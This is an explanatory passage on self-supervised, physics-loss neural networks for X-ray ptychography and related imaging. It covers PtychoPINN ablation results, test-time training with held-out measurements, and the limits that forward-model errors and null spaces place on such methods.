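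In *A unified self-supervised framework for single-frame Fresnel CDI and overlapped ptychography*, Hoidn, Henke and colleagues (2026) compared the Poisson loss with the absolute error in amplitude. In simulations with few photons, networks trained with the Poisson loss reached the same resolution with a tenth of the light. They also trained networks on real patterns from two X-ray facilities without reference objects. The method still depended on a conventional algorithm for the probe, and the probe stayed fixed during training.

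Training on real patterns exposes the network to actual noise and detector faults, but the network then learns only from the objects the laboratory measured. This is why the network trained on TP2 patterns reproduced the circuit board less sharply than one trained on synthetic objects.

### What each part of PtychoPINN-torch contributes

In 2025, Vong and colleagues tested the physics loss by removing parts of their network. Unlike a standard network, the complete version compares diffraction patterns in its loss, requires overlapping patches to agree, and arranges each group of four neighbouring patterns in a fixed order. For example, the pattern from the upper left always enters through the same channel.

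| Version | Training data | Results on real measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised: matches objects pixel by pixel | Real | Worst overall; little fine detail, but the best contrast between the nanoparticles (NCM) and their background |
| Physics loss only | Synthetic | Much better; scan lines on the circuit board (IC2) and nanoparticles, and muted contrast; best on the test pattern TP1 |
| Physics loss and overlap constraint | Synthetic | Few scan lines on IC2 but blotchy phase; generally worse than physics loss only on NCM and TP1 |
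| Physics loss, overlap constraint and fixed order | Synthetic | Consistent phase on IC2; best contrast inside the nanoparticles; worse than physics loss only on TP1 |

The physics loss made the largest difference, and the other two features helped only on some specimens. On TP1, the overlap constraint probably did harm because the recorded scan positions were inexact. Forcing two patches to agree blurs them if they are slightly misplaced. TP1 also has only 1,443 patterns, so there was less data to average out the errors.

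The first row of the table is not a fair comparison, because the team had to train the supervised version on real measurements to get reasonable images from it. The earlier test is fairer because both networks trained on the same synthetic patterns, and there the supervised network did much worse.

Even this test changes two things at once, since the supervised network also lacked the overlap constraint. But the version with only the physics loss lacked it too and still produced good images, so the loss probably explains most of the difference.

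The physics loss also removes the need to choose by hand how much amplitude and phase errors count. The supervised loss adds the two errors together, and the team weighted phase 50 times as heavily because the specimens had far more phase contrast. The physics loss compares diffraction patterns, so the balance depends on how strongly the object's amplitude and phase each affect the pattern.

### Training on each new measurement

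A loss that needs no labels can also adapt a network to the measurement it is about to reconstruct, which is called test-time training. PtychoPINN-CI uses a very limited form of this, fitting two scale factors to each dataset without changing the network's weights. According to *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data* (2026), a pretrained network often needs only a couple of samples to adapt, and the improvement can be large when the new data differs from the original training data.

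The network can fit the noise. In the one-value example, the forward model leaves the object unchanged, so the physics loss for a single measurement is (output − y)². If training reduces this loss to zero, the output equals the raw measurement, noise included. The table gives the squared error at three stages, starting from the network with a gain of 0.5.

| Stage | Gain | Error on typical objects | Error on a feature of 0.9 |
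|---|---|---|---|
| Before test-time training | 0.50 | 0.0050 | 0.0425 |
| Halfway | 0.75 | 0.0063 | 0.0156 |
| Complete | 1.00 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

Test-time training cuts the error on the unusual feature by three-quarters but doubles the error on typical objects. The physics loss falls to zero in both cases, so it cannot be used to decide when to stop training.

A second measurement of the same object can. If its noise is independent of the first and averages zero, then

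E[(output − y₂)²] = E[(output − x)²] + noise variance

Here the output comes from the first measurement, y₂ is the second measurement, and x is the true value. The noise variance does not depend on the output, so the output closest to y₂ on average is also closest to x. With a noise variance of 0.01, the score for typical objects would rise from 0.015 to 0.020 during test-time training, while the score for the unusual feature would fall from 0.0525 to 0.020. Estimating these averages reliably requires many pixels.

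The same equation makes it possible to train on noisy targets. *Enabling self-supervised learned primal dual with Noise2Inverse* (2026) applies this idea to tomography. It splits the X-ray views into separate sets and trains a network to take the views in one set and predict the reconstruction made from another. The noise differs between the two sets, so the network cannot learn to reproduce it.

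Other methods split the data from a single scan. *Zero-shot self-supervised learning of single breath-hold magnetic resonance cholangiopancreatography (MRCP) reconstruction* (2025), a study of bile and pancreatic duct scans, divides the recorded samples into three groups. The network reconstructs the image from the first group, the loss compares its predictions with the second, and the third is used for validation. To save time and memory, the study also freezes a pretrained network and trains only one stage added at its end.

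Khorashadizadeh and Béjar (2026), in *TomoTransformer*, pretrain a network on medical scans and ordinary photographs, then adapt it to real measurements by hiding some of the recorded X-ray views and training it to predict them from the rest. Even one scan supplies many training examples because the network works on small patches. They report that this adaptation improved the network's reconstructions of real synchrotron data from specimens including mouse brain tissue and a computer chip. A ptychography laboratory could similarly hide some diffraction patterns and train a network to predict them, because neighbouring patterns cover the same parts of the specimen.

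Adaptation can remove most of the speed that makes a trained network attractive. *STAR* (2026) timed several methods for reconstructing light fields, which record the direction of light as well as its position. With two input images, FSNet, a single-pass network, took 0.015 seconds and scored 31.4 decibels. DDIP, which adapts a diffusion model to each measurement, took 122 seconds and scored 36.5 decibels. DDIP was therefore about 8,000 times slower, but its squared error was roughly 70% lower.

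The higher score does not necessarily come from the adaptation, because DAPS, a diffusion method that keeps its weights fixed, scored 36.7 decibels in 139 seconds. Two minutes per image may be too slow with either method for a laboratory that wants to guide an experiment in progress. Adapting once per specimen or per change of beam would spread the adaptation time over many measurements.

### Limits of a physics loss

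A physics loss treats its forward model as correct. If the detector adds a background of 0.1 that the model omits, the loss is lowest when the object is too bright by 0.1. Before test-time training, this background caused an error of only 0.05 in the network with a gain of 0.5, so the training doubles the error. Held-out measurements with the same background do not reveal the problem, because their noise no longer averages to zero.

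In ptychography, the forward model assumes a thin specimen and exact scan positions. Hoidn and colleagues also list the assumptions that the beam is fully coherent and has a single wavelength, and that the probe and object are defined in the same plane. If any of these assumptions fails, training tends to make the network reconstruct the resulting mismatch with the measurements as part of the specimen.

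Training can adjust the uncertain part of the forward model along with the network. Hoidn and colleagues adjust the overall intensity scale this way, which can compensate for modest calibration errors. Conventional algorithms similarly estimate the probe. Each additional unknown makes it easier to fit the data with a wrong combination of object and instrument, so the measurements need enough overlap or variety to distinguish the object from the instrument.

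A physics loss also cannot restore detail that the instrument does not record. If the instrument multiplies some spatial frequency by zero, changing the object at that frequency does not change the predicted measurement, so the loss cannot guide the network towards the correct value. The network's output at that frequency stays as it was after training on synthetic data, or drifts as further training changes the shared weights.

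Mathematicians call the set of all such invisible changes the null space of the forward model. *ELIPPS* (2026) proves a precise version of this limit for a method that trains only on incomplete measurements. Under the paper's assumptions, the trained network agrees with the posterior mean except in the null space.

In brain imaging, the null space is the cone of frequencies where the factor d(k) is zero. A network could fill this cone with values typical of simple shapes and still reproduce the scan perfectly. Tilting the head moves the cone relative to the brain, so a second scan records some of the missing frequencies and can be used to check the network's values there.
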